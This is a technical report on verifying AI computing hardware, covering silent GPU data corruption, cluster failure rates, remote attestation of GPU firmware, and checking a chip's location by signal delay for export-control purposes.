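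Testing a GPU before installing it is not enough either. Only a quarter of the corruption cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked were found before deployment, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs, because many errors occur only with particular operations and input values. Detailed recording can even hide a fault. Two defective GPUs had lower error rates when the engineers added it, probably because it changed the timing of the calculations.

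The effect on a model varies. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of this fault. Most of the errors in individual calculations were small, but the models could still end up with different weights (the numbers a model learns) from models trained on healthy servers. In some cases the training loss, a measure of the error in the model's predictions, suddenly jumped.

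To find silent corruption, an operator has to check the answers themselves. One inexpensive method uses a property of matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training. Suppose that a GPU multiplies two small matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. Adding up the rows of the second matrix gives 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by those two numbers should give the same totals: 1×11 + 2×15 = 41, and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. If the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50, the second total would not match. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. AI chips round their numbers heavily, so the software has to distinguish faults from rounding errors.

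Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, combined such checks with comparisons between calculations that training repeats anyway. During 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, their system found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, a rate equivalent to one about every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 incidents had caused a visible failure. The system slowed training by less than 1 per cent.

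Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight of the faulty machines, and they detected faults in two. In one machine, a single flipped bit in memory had escaped ECC. Another GPU passed every offline test after a restart, but the same fault returned a month later, so a successful reset is weak evidence that a GPU is healthy.

Once engineers suspect corruption, they can find the faulty machine by repeating part of the job on different groups of machines. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first run uses six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group containing 12, 13, 14 and 15 produces an error. The second run groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 produces an error. Only machine 13 is in both groups. The method assumes that only one machine is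 faulty and that it produces an error in both runs.

### Published failure rates

Lablup's cluster of 504 GPUs had 17 failures in 55 days of 2025, or about one every three days. Five involved NVLink, two were memory errors, and in two cases a GPU lost its connection. The rest included unreachable servers and poor performance. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large job, mostly because operators had set them aside.

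The best-known older figures come from Meta, which reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs in 2024. That is roughly one interruption every three hours, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours, which is similar to Lablup's rate of about one failure per 39,000 GPU-hours. The two counts use different definitions, so the small gap is weak evidence of which chips are more reliable. The similar rates do suggest that the size of a job largely determines how often it stops. At these rates, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every half hour.

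Newer chips can have more errors of one kind and fewer of another. On Delta, 448 A100 GPUs had 34 uncorrectable memory errors in 895 days, while 608 of the newer H100s had 24 in only 146 days. Per GPU, the H100s had these errors about three times as often, largely because each has more than twice as much memory. However, the A100s had 1,922 NVLink errors and the H100s had none. Servers with either GPU were available more than 99 per cent of the time.

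Many interruptions to training have causes other than broken chips. Wan and colleagues counted incidents in 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance over three months. The largest group, 36 per cent, were errors in programs running on GPUs, which can come from either hardware or software. Another 17 per cent were deliberate restarts to change the code or data. Only 0.3 per cent were recorded as GPU memory errors. With automatic recovery, one three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 per cent of its time doing useful training.

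Fewer figures are available for other manufacturers' chips. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the rate of training failures on Meta's AMD MI350X chips has more than halved from its peak, partly because Meta dealt with memory faults and silent corruption that had appeared at large scale.

### Remote hardware debug ports

Sometimes the manufacturer's engineers cannot diagnose a fault from logs and tests and need to examine the chip's internal state. Most complex chips have a debug port for this, often based on the JTAG standard. An engineer can use the port's few wires to pause a processor inside the chip, run it one instruction at a time, and read or change its registers and memory. Manufacturers also use these ports to test chips in the factory.

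Using these wires normally requires someone to be at the circuit board, but a server maker can connect them to the management controller, which passes debug commands over the network. Intel's At-Scale Debug software does this for server processors, so an engineer can examine a crashed machine in a distant data centre without removing it from its rack.

An open debug port can bypass most of a chip's other protections. Someone who controlled it might copy secret keys, read a tenant's model from memory or alter firmware after the chip had checked its signature. Manufacturers therefore lock the powerful debug functions on chips they sell. They can lock them permanently by blowing fuses, which are tiny one-time switches in the chip, or require a signed authorisation that works on only one chip.

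The lock usually applies to the operator too, so an overseer wanting this access would need the manufacturer's help. The access would be a control channel and would expose far more than most inspections need. Evidence that the port is locked may be more useful to an overseer, and a chip can include it in signed proof of its firmware.

### What telemetry shows an overseer

Ordinary telemetry shows an overseer fairly well how much computing is happening. If 480 GPUs become busy together, stay above 99 per cent utilisation for days and pause at the same moments, they are probably training one model. Lablup's records show this pattern, with pauses about every two and a quarter hours, when the servers saved a copy of the model to shared storage.

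The model's size can also be estimated from storage traffic. Each of the 60 servers wrote about 20 gigabytes per save, or 1.2 terabytes in total. A saved copy often needs about 12 bytes for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), because it contains the parameter and two running averages used in training. That assumption gives an estimate of about 100 billion parameters, close to the actual 102 billion. The time between saves also changed when the developers began training on longer texts.

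These clues depend on how the operator has set up the job. ByteDance's software saves a copy after every training step to the servers' own memory and disks, with less than 1 per cent overhead, so its jobs need not show regular long pauses or bursts of storage traffic. An operator could adopt the same design to save time, so an overseer should not treat missing pauses as a sign of concealment. The clues also depend on what is monitored, since an agent that reads only GPU data would record the pauses but not the amount written to storage.

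Telemetry reveals much less about the purpose of the work. A model for designing medicines and one for designing toxins could use the same number of GPUs, draw the same power and save copies at the same intervals. To tell them apart, an overseer would need to see the training data, the code or the model itself.

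## How a chip proves its identity and firmware remotely

An operator can alter telemetry before an overseer sees it, because the operator's own software collects and sends it. In remote attestation, a chip uses a digital signature to prove to a distant party which device it is and what firmware it runs. This evidence is stronger than telemetry but covers less. The private key stays inside the chip, so software on the server can withhold or delay the chip's answer but can't change it without invalidating the signature.

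### The steps of attestation

Suppose a tenant wants to check a rented GPU before uploading a confidential model. The tenant uses a verifier, a program or service that checks the evidence a chip sends.

1. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU measures its firmware and settings, which means that it computes a hash of each.
3. The GPU signs the nonce and the measurements with a private key made for that device.
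4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and follows the GPU's certificates back to the manufacturer.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that the manufacturer has published.

In symbols, a GPU that receives the nonce $n$ and has the measurements $m_1$ to $m_j$ uses its private key $k$ to compute a signature:

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_k(n, m_1,\dots,m_j)$$

The verifier has the matching public key $K$ and, for each measurement, a set $R_i$ of acceptable values. It accepts the GPU only if all three of these conditions hold:

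$$\mathrm{Verify}_K(\sigma;\,n,m_1,\dots,m_j)=\text{true},\qquad \mathrm{Chain}(K)=\text{true},\qquad m_i\in R_i\ \text{for every}\ i$$

$\mathrm{Chain}(K)$ is true if a chain of valid certificates connects $K$ to the manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature using its own copy of $n$, so a replayed answer fails.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how NVIDIA's H100 proves its identity and firmware by intercepting messages between the GPU and its software. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key unique to each GPU into fuses. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the attestation key, which signs its reports. Different firmware therefore produces a different key, so altered firmware cannot simply reuse the genuine version's key.

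A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA. The verifier gets two of them from the GPU and three from the GPU's driver, but it replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root to authenticate a fake GPU. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. It then requests the signed report, which on an H100 contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component.

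An overseer who uses attestation sends the chip little more than a random number and doesn't need permission to change anything on it. The request still passes through software on the server and firmware on the chip, so a flaw in either could give an attacker a way in. But attestation creates much less exposure than an administrator account on the management controller would.

### The SPDM protocol

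The chip and the software that checks it need a common set of messages, which the SPDM protocol provides. Management controllers use SPDM to check a server's devices. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* reached version 1.4.0 in May 2025, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the protocol in 2026 as *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*.

NVIDIA (2025) lists the SPDM commands that its network devices accept, and they closely follow the steps above. The questioner first finds out which protocol version, functions and cryptographic algorithms the device supports. It then asks for hashes of the device's certificates (`GET_DIGESTS`), and for the certificates themselves (`GET_CERTIFICATE`) if it does not already have them. It uses `CHALLENGE` to make the device prove that it holds the private key, and `GET_MEASUREMENTS` to request the measurements.

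SPDM can run over many kinds of connection, including the MCTP network inside a server, so a management controller can query a device out-of-band. NVIDIA's attestation software instead collects GPU evidence in-band, through the driver.

A signed report describes the chip at one moment, and someone could change the firmware afterward. The current SPDM standard lets software subscribe to events, including one that a device sends when a measurement changes. NVIDIA's network devices use the older version 1.1, and their list of commands does not include subscriptions, so the verifier has to keep requesting new reports.

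### NVIDIA's attestation service

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a system in which the Attestation SDK, a software kit for developers, runs on the server and collects evidence from the GPU. The evidence goes to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), a cloud service that acts as the verifier. NRAS gets the reference values from another NVIDIA service and returns a signed result.

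The reference values are in files called Reference Integrity Manifests, or RIMs. NVIDIA generates and signs them when it builds a new version of the driver or of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. According to NVIDIA, the measurements cover the GPU's hardware configuration, its firmware, its state during startup and operation, and the small programs that the driver loads onto it. The manifests are public, and a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows how to list them. The list has a separate entry for each product and version.

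NRAS signs its result, so anyone who receives it from the tenant can check that it came from NVIDIA's service. NVIDIA runs the service inside a protected environment that can itself be attested. According to its privacy notice, the service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. A customer who uses it to check firmware therefore also tells NVIDIA that a particular GPU is in use and gives some indication of where.

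A tenant can withhold data until the machine passes the check. In a system that NVIDIA documents, the tenant's software runs on the rented server, but a separate service holds the secrets the software needs, such as the key to an encrypted file, and releases them only after verifying the evidence. The operator can still refuse to run the job, but it cannot get the key by substituting a machine that fails the check.

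### Eight GPUs, one with outdated firmware

Suppose the tenant rents a server with eight B200 GPUs, numbered 0 to 7. Seven of them run VBIOS version 97.00.D9.00.35, but GPU 5 missed an update and still runs 97.00.88.00.0F. The version numbers are hexadecimal, so 88 comes before D9. The tenant sends one request for all eight GPUs, and each returns its own signed report and certificates.

The verifier looks up the manifest for the version that each GPU reports. GPU 5 reports the old version, so the verifier compares its measurements with the old manifest, and they match:

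| Check | GPUs 0–4, 6 and 7 | GPU 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates and signature | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce | Matches | Matches |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | 97.00.88.00.0F |
| Measurements against the manifest for that version | Match | Match |
| Tenant's own rule: version must be 97.00.D9.00.35 | Pass | Fail |

Without the rule in the last row, the overall result would be a pass if the old manifest were still valid. The check establishes that the firmware is a release NVIDIA recognises, which may not be the latest. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* explains how customers can write such rules, and the results include the version numbers they need. NVIDIA's sample rule requires only that each device is a GPU and that its measurements match, so GPU 5 would satisfy it.

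NVIDIA can also make an old release fail verification for everyone by revoking the certificate behind its manifest or placing it on hold. According to a copy of NVIDIA's documentation on Socket, a site that indexes software packages, the SDK rejects manifests on hold unless the customer changes a setting. These measures partly address the risk that an administrator will use `ForceUpdate` to reinstall flawed firmware that NVIDIA once signed. The old signature still lets the firmware run, but a verifier can reject it. NVIDIA also blocks the reinstallation on some servers. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* notes that eight-GPU Hopper boards with firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier.

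### Reasons for a failed check

A failed check is weak evidence of tampering. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists several ordinary causes, including an expired certificate, a network fault, and a driver or VBIOS version for which no manifest exists. If the measurements do not match, the guide advises the user to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. It advises the user to stop using the machine and report it to the owner only if the mismatch persists.

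Even a persistent mismatch can have a legitimate cause. NVIDIA warned customers about a repair for Hopper GPUs that permanently disables a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements change, and driver versions before 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate. An inspector who treated every mismatch as a violation would have accused operators of tampering when the GPUs had only undergone a repair that NVIDIA designed them to allow.

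Verification sometimes produces no result. Intel (2026) warns users of its own verification service that the service returns an error if NRAS is slow or unavailable, and that the nonce may expire after a long delay. An overseer therefore needs a rule for missing results as well as failed ones. If the rule is too lenient, an operator with something to hide can avoid verification by blaming the network each time.

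### Attesting the CPU as well

A GPU depends on software that runs on the server's CPUs, and its attestation report does not cover all of it. A developer altered the GPU driver's main module, which runs inside the operating system, and the attestation still passed. A reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself, so something else has to check the driver.

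That check can come from confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it. The processor runs the tenant's virtual machine in a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose encrypted memory the operator's administrators cannot read. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor can also sign a measurement of the software loaded when the virtual machine started, which can include the driver.

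Intel's cloud service, Intel Trust Authority, combines the two kinds of evidence. A program in the virtual machine collects a signed report from the CPU and reports from up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU reports to NRAS. The tenant receives one signed token with an overall result for the GPUs, results for each GPU, and the CPU's results. Intel recommends this combination over checking the GPUs alone, because the virtual machine controls what goes to the GPU.

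NVIDIA extended confidential computing to GPUs with the Hopper generation. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys, so the operator cannot read the data travelling between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that also encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for a session only after the chain of evidence passes the checks.

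This design also limits what an intruder on the management network can do. Gu and colleagues explain that it is meant to keep the tenant's data secret even if an attacker controls the operator's software and the management controller. It is not meant to keep the machine running, so an intruder with the management controller could still cut the power, even if they could not read the model.

Gu and colleagues tested the protection on an H100 by reading the 16-megabyte address range where the GPU's control registers appear. With confidential computing on, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero, which suggests that the protection hides most registers. Another 1,042 locations still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what they do. The team also found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves some of the surrounding information readable. An attacker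 could see which operations were under way, and might be able to repeat or reorder them. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

### Which chips support which checks

According to NVIDIA's documentation, the company designed the SDK to collect evidence from GPUs of the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) onward. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, attests only Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200 and B300, and the newer Vera Rubin generation.

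| Use | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence through the Attestation SDK | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity checks in Fleet Intelligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Combined CPU and GPU attestation, as tested by Intel | H100 | B200 | Not listed |

An overseer who relied on Fleet Intelligence would therefore get no attestation from an operator's H100s, although the chips are capable of it. NVIDIA also lists its ConnectX-7, 8 and 9 network cards, BlueField-3 cards and sixth-generation NVLink switch chip as capable of attestation.

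### What a pass proves

If all eight of the tenant's GPUs pass, the verifier has confirmed that eight devices with NVIDIA-certified keys responded after it sent the nonce. It has identified each device and confirmed that the measured firmware and settings matched releases NVIDIA recognises. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result also reports whether secure boot (the check that the chip starts only signed firmware) is on and whether the debug functions are off.

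Every chip that correctly runs a firmware release from NVIDIA will pass the check, even if the release contains a mistake. A GPU with genuine firmware can also pass while silently returning wrong answers.

Attestation covers only the chips that the verifier queries. If an operator has declared 4,608 accelerators and 4,600 respond, the overseer knows that eight did not respond, but not whether they are broken, switched off or sold. If the operator also has 1,000 smuggled chips and never connects them to the verifier, all 4,608 declared chips can pass without revealing the smuggled ones. To look for undeclared chips, the overseer needs other evidence, such as sales records, electricity use or a site visit.

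A valid answer does not show where the chip is, either. The operator could forward the nonce to a genuine GPU in another country and send back its reply, though the verifier can time the signed reply to estimate the GPU's maximum distance.

### Attesting the workload

The GPU's report does not identify the model that the GPU is training, because it covers only the chip's firmware and configuration.

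The CPU's report gets closer, because it can identify the software that a virtual machine started with. An overseer that had approved one training program could check that the hash in the report matched that program's hash. But most training programs are general tools that read their instructions and data after they start, so the approved program would also have to keep a trustworthy record of what it read, for example by hashing the training data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) names two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing such records.

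Trusted hardware could also support narrower claims. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests on a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that outsiders can confirm the results without seeing the model's weights. The developer would reveal less than in an ordinary inspection, but everyone would still have to trust the hardware's maker.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari rated workload attestation on AI accelerators as still requiring research before governments could rely on it, partly because confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs. Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs have since weakened that objection for a single server, but the largest training runs use thousands of servers.

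Attesting the use of a finished model is closer to practice. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the services of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September and found that none of their APIs let a customer verify that a model was running inside a TEE, although the underlying technology is on sale. Ansari estimated that companies could offer this within two or three years, and attributed the delay to product decisions. Certifying that each answer came from a particular model and input would need more research. Ansari rated none of the 20 mechanisms in the study as adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself.

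These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, gave the same rating on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

Other researchers are trying to check the workload without trusting the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current going into a GPU with an external sensor. The test treated idling and inference (running a finished model) as permitted, and training as prohibited. A statistical model learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of short recordings of training, including training disguised in five ways. When the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training, the system detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

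The system also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm isn't enough to establish a rate, but if each GPU in a 4,608-GPU cluster triggered false alarms that often, inspectors would get more than 500 an hour. Inspectors would have to combine evidence over time or across GPUs. Kimpson warns that incomplete or corrupted recordings of the declared work can undermine the method, which is a concern if the operator supplies those recordings.

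*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) starts from the premise that commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to report how much they are being used. It explores whether a remote party can infer their usage by giving them tasks that need a lot of time or memory and observing how they perform. Like measuring current, this could at best show how busy a chip is or what type of work it is doing.

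### The manufacturer as maker and judge

NVIDIA puts the secret key into the chip, certifies the key, writes the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that checks chips against them. If NVIDIA approved malicious firmware, or a government forced it to, chips running that firmware would pass. If NVIDIA certified a key that was not inside any GPU, someone could use that key to attest a chip that did not exist.

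Outsiders have limited means of checking how attestation works on NVIDIA's GPUs. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA had identified different parts of the GPU as responsible for attestation in its patents and in a talk by its engineers. They could not determine which part was responsible because that part of the system is closed.

Customers can do some of the verification that NVIDIA would otherwise do. The reference values for NVIDIA's network devices come in a standard format, and the company supports customers who write their own verifiers. Intel can check GPU evidence with a local verifier instead of NRAS. For sites with no internet connection or with strict rules on where data may go, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers a local system called Trust Outpost, under an agreement with the company. These options reduce what NVIDIA learns about individual checks and keep attestation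 working if its service goes down. Customers must still trust NVIDIA, because the options use its certificates and reference values.

Petrie and Aarne propose a more thorough solution, in which a separate "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Anyone could audit the processor's open design, and updates to its rules could require approval from several parties. They estimate that new chips with the processor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development. Adding a separate device to existing accelerators would be faster, but the device might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

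The US government has legal power over NVIDIA and can demand its records, so it may accept the company's word for what genuine firmware looks like. A country that suspected the US government of working with NVIDIA would have much less reason to do so.

### Physical access to the keys

The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers with physical access to servers had extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD processors and could use them to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing. Anyone who has such a key can sign false evidence that looks genuine.

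Guards and locked rooms may be enough protection for a tenant of a large cloud company, but they don't help an inspector who suspects the operator, because the operator controls the building and employs the guards. NVIDIA's confidential computing design also doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU itself, such as opening the chip's package.

If the manufacturer learns that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the certificate, and verifiers will then reject the key. Discovering the theft is harder. Petrie and Aarne argue that an enclosure used for verification only has to show signs of tampering, not stop every attack, so that nobody can interfere with a large number of chips unnoticed.

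Inspectors could then check a random sample. If an operator had tampered with 5 per cent of 4,608 accelerators and inspectors examined 60 at random, the chance of missing every altered one would be about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5 per cent. This assumes inspectors recognise tampering. Sampling also works poorly against an operator who needs only one or two stolen keys.

### Signature schemes fixed in hardware

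Any signature scheme may turn out to have a weakness, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break the ones in common use. Websites can usually switch to a new scheme with a software update, but a chip may keep its secret key in fuses and its first startup code in permanent memory, which no update can rewrite. Ansari notes that hardware may need replacing if a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete.

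The standards are ahead of much of the equipment. DMTF has added signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers to SPDM, but the NVIDIA network devices that use SPDM 1.1 sign with an elliptic-curve scheme, P-384, which a quantum computer could break. Manufacturers can build newer schemes into future chips, and can use software to switch the signatures on manifests and verification results to newer schemes. For chips already in use, a manufacturer could in principle have a new key, held in updated firmware, signed with the old one. It would have to do this before the old scheme is broken, because after that an attacker could forge the old key's signature on a key of their own.

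## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A signed reply shows which chip answered but not where the chip was. The time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds cannot be in Beijing.

Much of the research on this method comes from cloud computing, where a customer may want to check that a rented machine is in the country named in the contract. *GeoFINDR* (2025), for example, locates the machine rather than the customer's data, because cloud companies keep copies of the data in several places. Brass and Aarne applied the method to export controls in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS, 2024).

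### The distance limit

A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a nonce and records the time. The chip signs the nonce, as it does in attestation, and sends it back. When the reply arrives, the landmark records the time again and checks the signature. The timing uses only the landmark's clock, so the chip's owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

The signal has travelled to the chip and back, so the distance $d$ between the landmark and the chip is limited by

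$$d\le\frac{v\,t}{2}$$

where $t$ is the round-trip time and $v$ is the signal's highest possible speed. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second. For a round trip of 12 milliseconds, or 0.012 seconds, the limit is

$$d\le\frac{200{,}000\times0.012}{2}=1{,}200\ \text{km}$$

The owner might have a connection faster than fibre, such as a radio link. At the speed of light in free space, about 300,000 kilometres per second, the limit rises to 1,800 kilometres.

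The round-trip time gives only the greatest possible distance to the chip, which may be much closer. A chip in the next room could take 12 milliseconds to answer over a busy network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence because a fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one does not show that it is far away.

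An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot send it early, because the reply must contain a nonce that the chip doesn't have until the challenge arrives. A relay beside the landmark does not help either, since the challenge still has to travel to the real chip and the reply has to travel back. As long as the assumed speed $v$ is at least the signal's true speed, delay can only make a chip look farther away.

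IAPS illustrates the limit with measured network delays. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The round trip averages 9.33 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka and cannot be in China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip takes about 48 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres from Osaka. That range includes Japan and most of China. The result gives investigators a reason to look into the chip, though it does not prove smuggling.

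Assuming the free-space speed can also make an honest owner's chip fail the check. The limit for the Tokyo chip would be 1,400 kilometres, just enough to include Shanghai. IAPS tried this stricter speed on real network delays and concluded that such failures might occur in more than half of cases.

### Combining several servers

One landmark puts the chip somewhere inside a circle. With several landmarks, the chip has to be inside all of their circles. Suppose the first landmark measures a delay of 12 milliseconds and a second one, 2,000 kilometres to the east, measures 10. The circles have radii of 1,200 and 1,000 kilometres, and they overlap only in a lens about 200 kilometres wide and 900 kilometres long. A third landmark to the north or south could shorten the lens.

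Landmarks near the chip narrow down its location the most. A reply within 1 millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres from the landmark, and slow replies measured from landmarks on other continents rarely add much information.

### Sources of error

At fibre speed, every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit, whatever caused it. Indirect cable routes are a common cause of extra delay. In an example from IAPS, data going from Moscow to New York passes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It travels 11,050 kilometres between cities about 7,500 kilometres apart.

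Some routes are much slower for their distance. IAPS found that the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the round trip to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A chip with a 356-millisecond delay could be up to 35,600 kilometres away, so the measurement can't rule out any location on Earth.

Congestion adds a delay that changes from moment to moment. Since it can only slow a reply, the landmark can repeat the measurement and keep the fastest result. A later seven-step design, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would repeat the measurement about 20 times and flag a chip only if suspicious results continued over hours or days.

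The chip also needs time to sign. If signing took 5 milliseconds, it would add 500 kilometres to the limit. The landmark could subtract a standard signing time, but then an operator who made the chip sign faster could make it look nearer than it was.

Most accelerators cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's CPU has to relay the messages. The seven-step design requires that the CPU only relay signed messages and never have access to the accelerator's key. Otherwise the CPU could respond in place of an accelerator that had been removed from the building.

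Landmarks can correct for some of these delays by timing signals sent between them. The distances between landmarks are known, so these measurements show how far a signal usually travels in a given time. The seven-step design uses a curve that about 95 per cent of such measurements fall below. The resulting circles are smaller than those from the basic formula, but they are no longer guaranteed to contain the chip.

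### Why the result is a region

Moving a chip 100 metres changes the round-trip time by one microsecond, far less than the normal variation in internet delays, so timing cannot identify a building. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said the result is a country-level location. He argued that this would still help BIS, the US export-control agency, separate the chips that are very unlikely to have been smuggled from those worth investigating.

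Near a border, it can be hard to tell even which country a chip is in. The Polish city of Gdansk is about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad, which is Russian territory, and a typical circle of possible locations around one would include the other.

Satellite positioning is accurate to a few metres in good conditions, but it is poorly suited to data centres. Walls and metal racks block the weak signals, so the owner would have to install an antenna. The owner could also fake the signal. IAPS cites researchers who faked signals with about $200 of equipment, and a University of Texas team that used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything.

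Europe's Galileo satellites offer signed positioning data, and the seven-step design suggests using it as a supplement near borders. A signature makes the data hard to forge, but an owner might still record the signal in one place and replay it in another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers sending timing messages by satellite instead of over the internet. This would probably also require antennas.

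### Demonstrations and measured accuracy

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on NVIDIA H100 chips, using Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an H100 prototype as rudimentary. Neither account gives a measured accuracy. The demonstration suggests that existing chips and rented servers can carry out the signal exchange, but it is weak evidence that they could locate a chip someone was trying to hide. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, NVIDIA's own software also estimates location from signal delays, using servers that NVIDIA runs.

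Google may have the most practical experience of tracking where chips are. Two people with direct knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, and of others in its data centres, for security. Google did not respond to a request for comment, and Reuters did not describe the method. Google's task is easier than a government's because Google controls the buildings and has no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

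The most detailed recent measurements come from Alpay and Alpay, who rented GPUs and located them with RIPE Atlas, a global public network of measuring devices. Using 168 devices, they placed a server with a B200 within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider had named. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which alone showed that the server was within 79 kilometres of it. The researchers discarded an impossibly short time from one further device, which they attributed to a wrong registered location.

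The test located an older V100 less precisely, to within 270 kilometres, because the nearest reliable device was farther away. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations. A cruder measurement, using signal delays to 30 distant servers, gave a smallest circle of 3,168 kilometres and could not distinguish Sofia, the claimed location, from Reykjavik.

These tests timed the server's network connection rather than a signed reply from the GPU. They indicate how much accuracy the internet allows, but a complete system would also have to account for the time the chip takes to sign its reply.

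Tests on ordinary computers have given similar results. The proposal for the seven-step design cites a median error below 100 kilometres in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks for *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a method by Sheng and colleagues. IAPS cites median errors below 10 kilometres where landmarks are plentiful and well placed.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for compulsory location checks, puts their accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). The B200 result fits that figure but the V100 result does not, so the figure is probably realistic only where coverage is good.

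### Attempts to fake the delay

An operator can slow a chip's replies by sending them on a detour, for example through a VPN, which passes traffic through another computer. This enlarges the circle in which the chip could be located. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) notes that the circle could grow to cover the whole globe, which would itself look suspicious. IAPS proposes a fixed time limit, with any chip that answers too slowly counted as unverified.

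Small delays are harder to notice. If a chip is registered in Gdansk but installed in Kaliningrad, its owner would need only a small delay to enlarge the circle enough to cover both cities.

Delaying replies to only some landmarks can mislead a system that calculates the chip's most likely location. According to IAPS, Gill and colleagues showed in 2010 that such attacks could move the apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. A system that checks only whether the chip could be in China is harder to fool, because extra delay never removes the chip's true location from a circle calculated with the basic formula.

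Unusually fast connections are a problem for systems that calibrate their estimates with normal internet delays. An operator can avoid most detours and queues by leasing dark fibre, which is spare optical cable that carries no other traffic. IAPS estimates that such a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

Light travels through dark fibre at the ordinary fibre speed, so using it does not defeat the basic formula. A round trip between Shanghai and Osaka on a straight cable would take about 14 milliseconds, which gives a distance limit of about 1,400 kilometres. The chip still could not pass as being outside China.

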